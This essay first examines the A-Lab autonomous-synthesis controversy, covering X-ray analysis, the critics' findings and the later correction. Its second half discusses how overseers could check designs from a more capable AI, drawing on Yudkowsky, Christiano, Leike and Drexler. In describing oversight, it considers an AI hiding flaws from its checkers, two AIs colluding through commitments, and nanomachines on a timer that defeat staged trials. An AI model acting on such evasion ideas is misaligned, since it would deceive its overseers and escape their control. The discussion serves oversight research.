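The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes materials that computers have predicted. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

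Researchers chose the targets from a database of calculated crystal structures. Software trained on published recipes then proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the result and X-rayed it for eight minutes. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software usually tried another recipe, and it tried 353 recipes in all.

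X-ray diffraction identifies a crystal by the spacing of its layers of atoms. Layers a distance d apart strongly reflect X-rays of wavelength λ only at an angle θ where reflections from neighbouring layers reinforce each other:

λ = 2d sin θ.

The grains in a powder face every direction, so one scan picks up all the sets of layers. The scan produces a graph with peaks at the angles that correspond to the spacings between layers. The peaks' heights depend partly on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

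To interpret the graph, the A-Lab used a neural network to suggest which compounds were present, then confirmed them by Rietveld refinement. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) defines Rietveld refinement as fitting a model of the crystal to the whole measured pattern by least squares. A program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure should produce, then adjusts details such as the spacings to minimize the sum of the squared differences from the measurements. The program can only fit the structures it is given, so a good fit does not rule out others.

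### Known compounds that looked new

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab's analysis online soon after the paper appeared. He then worked on a fuller review with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none of the materials was new.

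They looked most closely at 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. They found at least one problem in 35 of them, and more than one in many.

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
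| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Disorder was the most common problem. In a disordered crystal, the atoms' positions form a regular pattern, but two elements share some of those positions at random. Disorder is difficult to calculate, so the database contained only ordered structures, with a definite element in each position. The team treated a structure as new if the main catalogue of known crystals didn't list it. An ordered version of a known disordered compound could easily pass this test because it didn't match the compound's entry.

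For example, an X-ray scan can distinguish the predicted version of the oxide Mg₃NiO₄ from a disordered one. In the predicted version, layers containing both magnesium and nickel alternate with layers containing only magnesium, and the pattern repeats every 0.42 nanometres. With the usual X-ray wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, Bragg's law gives θ = 10.6°. Instruments plot twice this angle, so a peak should appear at about 21°. In the disordered version, every layer has the same average mix of metals, so reflections from neighbouring layers cancel at this angle and there is no peak.

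The A-Lab's scan had no such peak. The measured spacing was also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's, as expected if the two had simply mixed in the recipe's three-to-one proportion. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was a kind of mixture chemists had studied for years.

For other compounds, the scan could hardly have distinguished a new ordered material from a known disordered one. The A-Lab reported five compounds of lead, antimony and a third metal, all related to Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used. The catalogue already listed a disordered version of each. In one of the five, the third metal is tin. A tin atom has 50 electrons and an antimony atom has 51, so swapping them barely changes the X-ray pattern.

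The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which made their data worse than the originals, and they didn't claim that their own fits were definitive. They argued that anyone reporting a new material should first show that known materials can't explain the evidence.

### Seventeen days to make, two years to correct

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave's first comments in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he provided extra data and maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

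The team went further in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues), published in January 2026. They said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, then analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 out of 57. (These are not the same 36 samples that the critics examined most closely.)

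The two sides disagree about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. As with the strawberries, success depends on how closely the object has to match its description. They also disagree about what was in the samples. For one potassium manganese oxide, Leeman and colleagues thought a known compound with a different structure explained the main peaks better.

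The A-Lab finished an experiment every 69 minutes on average, because its furnaces could heat many samples at once. The critique appeared in a journal 99 days after the original paper, and the correction came after 782 days. Most of that time was probably not spent on analysis, so it can't be compared directly with the 17 days. As a rough estimate, if a specialist needed half a day to analyse each scan properly, 353 scans would take about eight months of working days.

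Before the experiment, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) said that the A-Lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a person. At that rate, expert analysis becomes the bottleneck unless software can do it reliably. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person would have to determine what the laboratory had made until AI systems could account for disorder.

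The A-Lab still uses people for this. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (November 2026) describes a run of 1,035 samples. Newer software ranked possible combinations of compounds for each scan, and human experts then evaluated the results. Robots failed to recover 26 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded nine more because the X-ray fits were poor.

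### How often a predicted material forms

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) used a stricter definition of success. The researchers tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or close to stable. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, usually for no more than two or three minutes in total. They then kept some samples at 1,000°C for a week so the atoms could settle into place.

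Eight of the 34 formed an ordered crystal with the intended composition, though two of these had a different atomic arrangement from the one predicted to be most stable. Ten others were disordered, and eleven separated into several compounds. One formed an unrelated disordered crystal, and the researchers could not identify what had formed in the remaining four.

Three of the eight successes were entirely new compounds, all containing platinum, and three were already known. The researchers found the earlier reports of those three only when they searched the literature more thoroughly. One was in the main catalogue of known crystals, although a database had labelled it theoretical. Confirming that a compound is new requires searching earlier work as well as measuring the powder to identify it.

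The X-ray problem recurred with iron and cobalt, whose atoms also differ by one electron. For two compounds containing both elements, the extra peaks that would reveal an ordered arrangement are at most 0.04% as tall as the tallest peak. The researchers listed the two compounds as disordered but said they could equally be the predicted compounds.

Success rates in this field vary enormously, as the other experiments that Di Gianluca and colleagues review make clear.

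| Compounds attempted | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 from one well-understood chemical family | 15 | The predicted ordered structure, not reported before |
| 15 sulfides and selenides | 0 | The predicted compound |
| 57 by the A-Lab | 36 | The target, ordered or partly disordered, even if reported before |
| 16 from a database | 7 | The target, though six had reportedly been made before |
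| 34 by Di Gianluca and colleagues | 8 | An ordered crystal of the target composition, including three already known |

The choice of targets may matter as much as the quality of the predictions. In the last experiment, all eight successes were among the 11 compounds that passed computer checks for stability against other compounds, stability against vibration and a low risk of disorder. This filter is promising, but the researchers identified it from the same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds.

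AI also helped with the checking. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, searched the literature and ran X-ray fits as the researchers instructed, and the researchers made the final decision about each structure. They tested only which structures had formed, so any useful properties of the new compounds remain unmeasured.

### Three questions about the same object

Someone checking one of these objects may want to know whether it works on the inputs tried, whether it is what its producer says it is, or whether it does anything else. Thompson answered the first question for his circuit by testing it. The A-Lab dispute was mostly about whether the powders were what their producer said they were, since they didn't have to perform any function.

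Automated laboratories can now find better materials quickly when the desired property is quick to measure. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* (2026) reports on one that searched billions of possible recipes and found brighter light-emitting crystals in half a day. Brightness can guide such a search because the laboratory can measure it in every sample. But measuring brightness doesn't show how long the crystals will keep glowing or whether they are safe to handle.

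AI can also shorten the search. 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, describes work at Duke University in which an AI system recommended settings for growing semiconductors only a few atoms thick. The material grew on the first attempt, when students had expected months of trial and error. But 孙 points out that the hard part is often making something reliably a hundred times. One success in one attempt is weak evidence of reliability, because the true success rate could be as low as 5% by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. Published recipes may also depend on one laboratory's equipment, much as Thompson's circuit depended on one chip.

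Some announced discoveries are still only designs. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven AI models, since overtaken by newer ones, on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4 computed discoveries per run, but only one of all their proposals had a plausible way to make it. The company is trying to make the materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that every study state whether it reports a design, a material someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

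The hardest question to answer fully is whether an object does anything besides what it was made to do. A sample could count as an A-Lab success even if nearly half of the powder was other compounds, and a test of the target's properties might not reveal what those compounds do. Untargeted chemical tests would help identify unknown ingredients, but they would not show how the material behaves in every condition in which someone might use it.

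Understanding part of a mechanism can sometimes replace a test that would take too long. A five-second test of Thompson's circuit would almost certainly miss a sudden change in behaviour that came after months of working correctly. The researchers who later analysed the circuit found that it settles into a fixed state each time the input voltage goes high, which happens at least a thousand times a second with either tone, so a fault that builds up slowly is very unlikely. They could establish this without knowing how the circuit tells the tones apart.

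## What overseers could do when the engineer is more capable than they are

Researchers could rule out one kind of fault in Thompson's circuit without fully understanding it, partly because nobody had designed the circuit to fool them. An AI system that is much better at engineering than its overseers might try to fool them. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky argues that people would then have no safe way to check the system's most important work.

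### From a drawing to its consequences

Yudkowsky claims that people can't inspect an AI's output and tell whether the consequences will be good, because the output first has to pass through the real world, which is huge and which they only partly understand. He also claims that nothing people can check is powerful enough to be "pivotal", meaning that it would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Applied to a machine or a molecule, the argument goes roughly like this:

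1. People ask the AI for a design because they can't produce it themselves, so the design relies on something they don't know.
2. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the object will do.
3. The AI may have chosen the design for an effect that they wouldn't want.
4. They therefore can't safely approve the object from its drawings.
5. If the object is powerful enough to be pivotal, its harm could be irreversible, so they can't safely build it and see what happens.

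Step 1 doesn't always hold, because sometimes people lack only time. A computer that tries a million mixtures of ordinary metals may find a better alloy without using any physics that metallurgists don't know. Step 2 matters less when the requirement is a visible benefit, such as cool air, than when it is the absence of harm.

Step 5 covers only objects that could do irreversible damage. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano doubts that a single pivotal act is necessary. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. If he is right, overseers can reject designs they can't check and still use AI to reduce the danger.

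Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident about checking, since people in nearly every field of research and development find checking work much easier than producing it. He later gave graphics chips and quantum computers as examples, particularly when the checker can run experiments on them. Experiments quickly show whether a graphics chip is fast, but they can easily miss a hardware Trojan. And the strings from Quantinuum's quantum processor took far longer to check than to produce.

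### Machines that search and people who judge

Christiano's plan to have AI systems find hidden flaws and people confirm them depends on confirming a flaw being much easier than finding it. This was true of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, although they could read every line. Once Percy Heawood pointed out the gap, others could see it too.

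Jan Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) described how to build on this difference level by level. People can judge level-one tasks by themselves. They can judge level-two tasks with help from an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. For example, a person who could never find every bug in a large program may be able to confirm each bug that an assistant points out. Leike acknowledged that the assistant may miss some bugs, and that at higher levels it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant because people can't directly judge its work.

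He proposed planting flaws to measure how much an assistant helps people find them. Researchers take a real answer, make a subtly worse version, and test whether people find the flaw more often with the assistant than without it. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read AI-written criticism. An audience member pointed out that an assistant might instead learn to recognise signs of tampering. The planted flaws also include only the kinds that somebody thought of, as with practice bugs in an embassy.

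Another critic asked how a cycle of finding and fixing problems could ever justify a claim that none remain. Comparing two lists of flaws can help a little, by giving an estimate of how many are left. Suppose one assistant finds 20 real flaws in a design, another finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second assistant found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If its 15 flaws are also 60% of the total, the design has 25. The two assistants found 23 between them, so about two are probably left.

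This estimate assumes that the assistants search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two assistants with similar training tend to miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. An adversarial producer would choose a flaw that neither can recognise, and such a flaw would not affect the estimate.

### When a flaw takes a laboratory to confirm

A mathematician can confirm a gap in a proof by reading the proof, but how easily someone can confirm a flaw in a physical object depends on the kind of flaw. If an assistant reports an unexpected wire three millimetres below the surface, a technician can drill there. If it predicts that a new alloy will crack after nine years in seawater, the direct test takes nine years. If it warns that a drug will cause liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing even one case,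 and more to show that the drug was responsible.

The assistant may be able to suggest a faster test, such as a week in hot, concentrated brine. Someone then has to judge whether the results predict what nine years in the cold sea would do. Leike discussed a similar problem in software, where proving that a bug exists may take a test so complicated that people need another assistant to check the test.

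False alarms also take a long time to rule out. If an assistant raises 500 plausible objections and each takes a month of laboratory work to check, one laboratory would need more than 40 years to check them all. Overseers could reject any design with an unresolved objection, but then a careless or dishonest assistant could block every good design.

AI systems can do some of the laboratory work. Clark describes SciResearch-Eval, a benchmark in which AI agents design experiments to measure how a material responds to heat. They interpret the results with a simulator that may be physically wrong, and for each property they must give a range they are 95% sure contains the true value. Testing this skill is useful because an assistant that trusts a faulty simulator could confidently dismiss a real flaw. The benchmark can score the agents because its designers know the exact answers, which overseers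 checking a new material would not know.

### Asking for something simpler

Overseers can also require designs they can check. Many websites do this with text. It is hard to tell whether web code is harmless, so they make users write in a restricted format that can't express most harmful things. An overseer of machines could similarly require standard parts, visible wiring and no software where a spring would work.

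A simpler design gives a producer fewer places to hide an addition and makes honest mistakes easier to see. It usually performs worse, though, as with Huang's messaging device and the quantum circuit with built-in error detection.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) discusses turning part of what an AI has learned into code that people can formally verify, but some knowledge may be impossible to convert this way. It notes that a physicist can usually write a program for steering a rocket but can't write down exactly how they recognise their mother. An AI's best designs may depend on the second kind of skill.

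Another way to simplify a design is to have a separate AI remove everything the design doesn't need. Drexler (2015) proposed something like this for AI systems in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. A trusted process would rebuild a system in the most compact form that still performs its tasks, which would tend to discard hidden plans without anyone having to understand them. For a machine, the result depends on which tasks the process tests, so a boiler tested only in normal operation would lose its safety valve.

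Even a design simple enough to take in at a glance may have effects that people can't foresee. Thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, has only 29 atoms, and chemists knew how they were arranged. Requiring simple designs would therefore stop an adversarial producer from hiding a device inside a machine, but not from proposing a small molecule with a known structure and an effect nobody had looked for.

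### Conservative designs

Drexler's work on nanotechnology suggests the stricter rule of accepting only designs that existing physics can analyse with a wide margin for error. He used this approach in exploratory engineering, which Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also calls scientific roadmapping. Exploratory engineers work out plausible designs for things nobody can build yet. They can't test these designs, so they choose parts whose behaviour they can calculate, even if other parts would work better.

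Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, answer the objection that one hidden error could make such a design worthless. They use Drexler's example of a machine with five essential parts, such as a motor and a pump. Suppose there are ten possible ways to make each part, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one workable option exists for every part is

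(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995.

This is a good argument that some version of the machine is possible, but it is not evidence that a particular version works. If the designer picks one option for each part, the chance that all five work is 1 in 32. An overseer is usually deciding whether to approve one particular machine, so the relevant figure is 1 in 32.

Wide margins help with a particular machine when the uncertainty is about something the analysis includes. If engineers are unsure of a beam's strength by a factor of three, they can make it three times as strong. Margins help much less with failures the analysis leaves out, and an adversarial producer would look for one of these. The threefold margin on the Flight 232 disk, for example, assumed flawless titanium.

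The rule also excludes many good designs. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* points out that living cells already build molecules with great precision, using principles quite different from the scaled-down mechanical engineering Drexler proposed. An overseer who approved only stiff, predictable machinery would have to reject anything that worked like a cell, including many possible medicines.

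### Proofs about a model

An AI could also supply a mathematical proof that its design is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. This guarantee requires three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave. A safety specification states the property that people want. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Overseers could apply the same approach to objects that an AI designs.

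The world model only has to cover future effects that are relevant to the specification, but it should cover all of them and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen. Suppose a certain steel breaks at a stress between 400 and 500 megapascals. The model can allow for the whole range, and the verifier can prove that the stress in a tank made from this steel never exceeds 250. But if a weld in the finished tank contains a hollow and breaks at 200, the tank can burst even though the proof is valid, so somebody has to inspect the weld.

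In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that this approach moves the problem without solving it, because its supporters still have to convince him that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal errors. They proved nothing about the landing, or even about whether a transistor in the computer would fail. Dickson notes that about half of Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

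He is even more doubtful about biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating them for years. One supporter of formal verification replied that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. They largely do, but knowing the laws doesn't make the calculation feasible.

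A commenter argued, more convincingly, that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This looks far more achievable, since the verifier only has to show that the machine will refuse listed sequences. But it is a targeted test, like looking for the OSCS peak in heparin, so a harmful sequence that isn't on the list would pass.

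More recent work treats the model's accuracy as a central problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says that sound models of physical laws are still hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that keep improving their models as they act and can detect and correct departures from the specification. For a bridge, this might mean sensors that raise an alarm when the structure bends more than the model allows. The alarm would help if the bridge weakened gradually, but not if it failed suddenly.

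A model that predicts well on average can still be wrong in the cases that matter. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through observation, planning, execution or feedback.

The specification can be wrong too. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI that gives him a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He could check the logic but not the assumptions about what he wants, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that there are fundamental limits to specifying safe behaviour through software, data and rules, and looks to physical engineering as well. A physical limit can be very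 simple. A chemical plant that never holds more than a litre of a poison can't release ten litres, whatever its software does.

Formal proof offers one unusual protection against an adversarial producer, since a sound verifier rejects an invalid proof however clever its author is. Such a producer would do better to supply a valid proof about a misleading model of the object. Overseers therefore need to write the model themselves or check it thoroughly, and measure the finished object to see whether the model applies to it. Both jobs may take far more work than running the verifier.

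### Watching the work or doing it

Manufacturers already rely on validated processes for products they can't fully inspect. Overseers of an AI-run factory could go further and watch every step, as American guards did on the upper floors of the Moscow embassy. This would catch substituted materials, skipped steps and unauthorised additions.

Watching the work as it is done takes a lot of people, as it did at the Soviet embassy site in Washington. An automated factory has fewer workers but may carry out thousands of steps an hour, so overseers would have to rely on cameras and software. If the AI controls the cameras, the recordings are of little use.

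A simpler arrangement is for the AI to supply only the design, while people build the object with their own materials and machines. This prevents the AI from adding anything during construction, but people will still reproduce any harmful feature in the design. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI orders proteins from ordinary laboratories and persuades someone to mix them, which produces the first stage of a tiny factory. Everyone involved could follow the instructions perfectly, and supervisors would see nothing wrong.

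### Separate builders and separate instruments

Overseers can supervise better when they have something to compare the product against. They could give the same drawings to several producers who have no contact with one another, then look for differences between the objects. If each of five producers has an independent 20% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all five are is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Even then, they would all have to make the same addition in the same place to avoid detection.

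The calculation fails if all five factories run copies of the same AI system, because their dishonesty would hardly be independent. The comparison also misses anything harmful in the shared drawings. To catch that, overseers could ask for separate designs that meet the same requirement, but the resulting objects would differ almost everywhere, so overseers could compare only their behaviour, which would not reveal a dormant function.

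Separate instruments can also miss the same flaw. Two X-ray machines from different makers protect against a dishonest maker, but neither would detect a poison that absorbs X-rays just as the surrounding material does. An ultrasonic scan or a chemical test would fail for different reasons, so it might detect what the X-rays miss. Overseers would have to pay for a second set of equipment and, if they use separate builders, at least a second object.

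In his 2015 proposal, Drexler applied the same idea to the AI system that designs the object. Some components would generate designs, while others would simulate them, score them or explain them to users. Each would have narrow knowledge and could start every task from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier ones. He conceded that a system built this way could still be too dangerous, because there is no sharp boundary between planning a circuit and planning a strategy.

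Yudkowsky expects that using one AI to check another's designs will fail once the AIs are intelligent enough. In his example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs a tiny machine, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves the machine. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, the two can cooperate without exchanging a message.

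Drexler disagrees, arguing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that overseers can disrupt collusion by giving AI systems opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication. Competing systems would propose plans and criticise one another's, and people would choose among the plans. No component would have to be reliable by itself. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* reports that Christiano also thinks it is possible to prevent AI systems from colluding.

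According to Yudkowsky, checkers with human-level intelligence couldn't make this kind of deal, because they couldn't verify the designer's commitment. Overseers could therefore use limited programs as checkers wherever checking only means comparing. The software that compared microchips with their layout files, for example, had no goals to bargain over. Such a program can help show whether several factories built the same thing, but it can't judge whether a new design is dangerous.

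### Trials that start small

After all these checks, overseers can still limit the damage from a mistake by letting a few people use the object before everyone does. Suppose they want a billion people to use it eventually and start with 1,000. If a trial finds no harm among n people, the 3/n rule gives 3/n as an upper limit on the rate of harm. If the first 1,000 people are unharmed, the limit is 3 in 1,000, so the worst case for a next group of 100,000 is 300 people harmed. The worst case is the same for a trial of any size if the next group is 100 times as large.

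| Growth at each step | Trials before a billion people use it | Time if each trial lasts two years | Worst case at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 | 12 years | About 30 people harmed |
| 100 times | 3 | 6 years | About 300 people harmed |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 4 years | About 3,000 people harmed |

These limits hold with 95% confidence at each step, assuming that the people in the trial resemble those who come next and that any harm appears and gets noticed within two years. Slower growth limits the number of victims but delays the benefits. If the object is an important medicine, the delay could cause more deaths than the slower growth prevents.

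An adversarial producer can defeat trials by delaying the harm. The tiny machines in Yudkowsky's scenario would spread through the air, enter people's blood and attack at the same moment, set by a timer, so a trial of any size would look safe until it was too late to stop them. An outdoor trial of machines that copy themselves also can't be reversed. Trials are much safer for things that people can switch off or collect afterward.

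Yudkowsky stresses that people get no second chance if a sufficiently dangerous system fails. Christiano agrees, but thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures beforehand. He expects other AIs to have done slightly less impressive things before any AI can design advanced nanotechnology. If so, overseers will have practised checking less dangerous designs. That practice will be less useful if the later systems are better at hiding faults.

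When a trial fails, overseers still have to find out why. Wentworth gives the example of a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, the person who made one connector may not know whether it caused the failure, and finding out could be a large project in itself. Testing the parts separately beforehand would narrow the search, though it would miss faults that appear only when the parts work together.
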